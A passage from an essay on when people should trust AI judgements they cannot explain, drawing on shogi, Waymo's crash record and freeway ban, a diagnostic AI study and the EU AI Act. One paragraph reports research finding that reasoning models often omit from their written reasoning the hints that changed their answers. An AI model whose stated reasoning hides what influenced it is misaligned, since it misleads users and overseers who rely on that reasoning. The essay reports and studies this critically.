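Masataka Sugimoto, Fujii's teacher, raised a related worry in *Choose better, not best*, a Mitsubishi Electric interview from January 2025. He said that young players use AI skilfully but that human experience and intuition get somewhat neglected. He thinks AI can provide knowledge, but a teacher has to show pupils what to do with it. Habu's concern in 2026 was slightly different. He wanted players to know the logic behind a move, and a player could trust intuition, as Sugimoto recommends, without knowing it.

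Sugimoto added that many professionals choose a move they believe in over the one that AI rates best. The survival of the ranging rook, his own speciality, is consistent with that. He admitted that this might be professional pride. He was also giving his impression as a teacher, not comparing pupils' results.

Cerioli and colleagues warn, much as Habu does, that without carefully designed teaching tools, learners may passively copy what AI gives them and leave the reasoning to it. Their study did not test this, because it measured games and not how the players had prepared for them. A program that shows the best move makes copying easy, but a player can also use it for practice, as Toyoshima did. Professionals may also learn more than beginners from an unexplained move, because they already know more about the game.

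*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models can now justify their moves in English and suggests that this might speed up human learning, but it does not measure the effect. Researchers could test this directly by showing one group of players a program's moves and another group the same moves with reasons, then comparing the two groups on positions new to both.

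## Should people trust an unexplained AI judgement outside games?

Whether people should trust an unexplained AI judgement depends mainly on how well they can test it and what happens if it is wrong. A shogi player can test an unexplained move at home, and a bad move means only a lost game. Habu also spoke about society at large in the Keidanren discussion of July 2017, and his remarks there support different answers.

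### What Habu expected of society

Habu also urged caution because, he said, AI cannot learn and draw conclusions at the same time. People new to drones can soon recognise them after seeing a few, but an AI system can do so only if its training data included them. Since the world is full of things missing from the data, he questioned whether people should depend on AI completely.

Taken literally, the claim is outdated, because current AI models can often identify a new kind of object from a description or a few examples supplied with the question. But models still make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, and such inputs can look ordinary to a person. Uehara gives the example of a panda photograph with added noise too faint for people to notice. The system classified the altered photograph as a sheep, with a probability of more than 80 percent.

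Later in the discussion, the moderator asked Habu what it would take for society to accept AI. This time he did not mention explanations. He recalled that people were a little reluctant when automatic gates replaced station staff who punched tickets by hand, but that nobody now thinks about the gates. He thought people would probably get used to AI in the same way. He expected self-driving cars to be the symbolic case, because they would affect so many people. If their introduction went smoothly, he thought, people would accept AI more easily in other fields. He also thought it natural that society would come to rely on AI for infrastructure, energy and food, since AI is best at optimisation.

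People don't ask how a ticket gate works once they've stopped noticing it. If AI becomes just as ordinary, few people will want the explanations that Habu said society needed.

The ticket-gate remark and the call for explanations conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a forecast and the second is a recommendation. On the most charitable reading, Habu wanted somebody to explain AI while it was new and experts to keep understanding it afterwards, so that everyone else could safely stop thinking about it. This fits his wording, since he spoke of explaining a technology to its new users. Only the magazine's printed summary made acceptance of AI depend on solving the black-box problem.

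Even on this reading, the comparison with ticket gates has a weakness, because engineers understand the gates even though passengers do not. Uehara makes the same point about spectrometers, which measure light. A scientist may use one without knowing how it works because other scientists know. With deep learning, even specialists may be unable to say why a system succeeds, and getting used to the system would not change that.

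### Why shogi is an easy case

Shogi's rules are fixed, and every position uses the same kinds of pieces and the same 81 squares, so nothing like Habu's drone can appear. Each game also has a clear result. At one game a second, the speed Habu mentioned, a developer could test a new version on almost 29,000 games in eight hours, and nobody gets hurt if the program plays badly.

Few other uses of AI have all these advantages. Habu called shogi a world in which everything can be settled in cyberspace, and said AI would next enter a more complicated world with many constraints. Anzai pointed out that shogi programs generate their own data by playing each other, whereas medical data must come from living people. It may also take years to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

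Being lost is also more dangerous outside games. The professionals in Habu's 2026 helicopter comparison risk only losing a game, but a doctor or driver in the same position may injure someone.

### Can a good record replace reasons?

People often trust things they cannot explain because those things have worked before. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. In *The Age of AI: From What Point Do We Believe?* (2022), Takuya Shinohara of the research institute NLI gives the example of a pocket calculator. Hardly anyone knows how it works, yet nobody checks its sums by hand. If a system has a long record of being right, demanding reasons as well may only delay something useful, because a person's reasons can be wrong and a record at least measures results.

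Shinohara also explains the limit of this argument. In a black-box test, software engineers feed inputs into a program and look only at the outputs. However many tests the program passes, it may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Shinohara's example is a program that decides whether a date exists. If its programmer assumed that every fourth year is a leap year, the program would give the right answer for every date from 1901 to 2099 but would wrongly accept 29 February 2100. Testing only dates in that range would not reveal the fault, but anyone who read the relevant line of the program could quickly find it.

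Engineers usually compromise by having people who know the system test the cases they consider most important, rather than every input. Shinohara thinks AI will require something similar, since some of it will remain beyond human understanding. But it is hard to know which cases matter when nobody can read the relevant line of code.

### Waymo's record and California's freeway ban

Driverless cars, Habu's symbolic case, now have a safety record to examine. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, publishes data comparing its cars with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The rate was 82 percent lower overall, ranging from 65 percent lower in Los Angeles to 90 percent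 lower in San Francisco.

Because people do not report every crash to the police, Waymo assumed that 32 percent of injury crashes by human drivers were missing from the records and raised the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Crashes in which an airbag went off also fell, by 82 percent, without any such correction, so the overall result doesn't depend on the correction.

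The company analysed its own cars, but it publishes the data, and outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes serious enough for a police report. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that, across four markets, the cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, although they had more in Austin.

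Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the cars had not driven enough miles on them. The company also considers its mileage too low for a separate judgement about deaths. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of U.S. Route 101 that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

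The ban and the crash figures concern different roads, so they are consistent. A passenger who felt safe on the freeway because of the 82 percent figure would have relied on a record from other roads. The absence of injuries does not establish that the cars were safe either, because construction workers may be standing on a closed road, and a few harmless incidents are weak evidence of how often a harmful one would occur.

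Habu's warning about unknown inputs fits these events only loosely, because roadworks are common and Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with them. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May led the company to pause freeway trips nationwide. It updated its software and resumed the trips in late July, but the same kind of failure happened again in November, so the update evidently did not solve the whole problem. If engineers had understood exactly why the cars entered the closure in May, they would have had a better chance of telling whether the update fixed the cause. Explanations may therefore matter more to the people who repair a system than to those who ride in it.

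Before Waymo can resume freeway trips, the regulator requires it to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle. Waymo could do this by showing better results, without explaining each decision. Its cars still make more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. Many passengers have apparently got used to them, as Habu expected, though the introduction has not been smooth.

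Trust can also depend on conditions. Yamanishi told the Keidanren panel how Mitsubishi Electric's lifts respond to earthquakes. A lift checks itself after a moderate earthquake and restarts if it finds no fault, but after a strong one a person has to inspect it first. California has made a similar distinction between streets and freeways, but only after the cars had failed on the freeway.

### Medical diagnosis

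Medicine raises the question differently, because a doctor usually stands between the AI and the patient. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they named a disease. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI gave these results:

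| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

In the newer study, the physicians could consult reference materials for the hard cases. This answers one objection to the test of an earlier version of the AI. King and Nori (2025) had described that version in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* as more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues and had scored only 20 percent. They also thought that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. The newer study still found a large lead for the AI, and by adding typical cases it showed that the lead did not depend on rare diseases.

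A simulated case is in some ways easier than a real patient because someone has already written down the findings and knows the correct answer. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or have two illnesses at once, and a doctor can notice things that no question in the simulation would reveal. The study measured correct diagnoses, not whether patients recovered.

Even if the 83 percent held up in a hospital, the system would be wrong in about one hard case in six, and its record would not show which one. A health service choosing between systems can work with averages, so this matters less to it than to a doctor deciding whether to operate on one person. Uehara describes the same difficulty with AI that looks for early signs of breast cancer. A patient who learns only that she has a 90 percent probability of cancer may hesitate over surgery, and so may her doctor. They want a reason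 because it might help them recognise an exception.

### Would an explanation help?

An explanation is useful here only if it makes people follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. They received advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and in some conditions the AI also explained its advice.

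It was important that the AI was only as accurate as the participants, because anything that persuades people to agree with a much better AI will improve their score, even if they have learned nothing about when to trust it. In this study, people with AI advice did better than either people or AI alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement and made participants more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

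The participants were not specialists, and a doctor who knows the field may notice a bad reason that a layperson would miss. The result still counts against the idea that any explanation is better than none. A plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis could do harm by leading the doctor to dismiss a justified doubt.

The reason an AI gives may also not be the real one. Uehara points out that simplifying a huge calculation so that a person can follow it may leave out important information. Using a second AI to check the first one's explanation raises the same question about the second AI.

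In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found a way to check, in some cases, whether a language model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

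Both models are old as of December 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The test also covers only influences that the researchers planted. But it shows that a detailed, sensible explanation can omit what changed the answer. In a medical case, the omitted influence might be a note in the file suggesting what a colleague already suspected. The doctor would then mistake the AI's diagnosis for an independent second opinion when it was partly based on the colleague's suspicion.

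### Answers that people can check

People can trust some answers without a record or a faithful account of how the AI found them. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, whose central proof came from an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could solve it for n numbers in much fewer than about n² steps. The new method refutes that assumption because it needs only about n to the power of 1.9992, though for a million numbers this would save only about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring other overhead.

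The model that produced the proof may be as much a black box as any other, but mathematicians can check that each step is correct without knowing how the model arrived at it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also simplified and strengthened the proof, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

In Shinohara's comparison, people using an abacus confirm the calculation as they go, whereas people using a calculator simply receive the answer. People can also check a proof or a forced checkmate in shogi step by step. Most medical and driving decisions can't be checked this way, though some allow a partial check. If an AI flags a possible cancer, a biopsy can confirm it before anyone operates, even if nobody knows why the AI flagged it. Where such a check is easy and safe, it may be worth more than an explanation. A car with one second to determine whether a lane is closed has no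 comparable check.

### A legal right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets people ask an organisation to explain some decisions it makes about them using AI. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

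The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. Someone refused a loan because of a credit score could therefore ask what part the score played. The article requires the organisation that used the system to explain this, which resembles Habu's call for a person who can explain and Yamanishi's concern with accountability. It does not clearly require the organisation to explain how a neural network arrived at the score, so a bank might explain its decision properly without knowing how the score was produced.

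Article 86 excludes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including road traffic management and the supply of water, gas and electricity. These areas overlap with those where Habu thought it would be natural to rely on AI. The exclusion is defensible because a power grid serves everyone at once, and testing and supervision probably protect the public better than individual explanations would. But a system's good average record doesn't protect a rejected applicant, since the decision about that applicant may still be wrong.

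Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026, so by December the right had applied for four months. But in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on the list. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, but the right covers only systems that count as high-risk. Where the rules that decide this do not yet apply, a person who asks for an explanation may first have to argue that the right covers the system.
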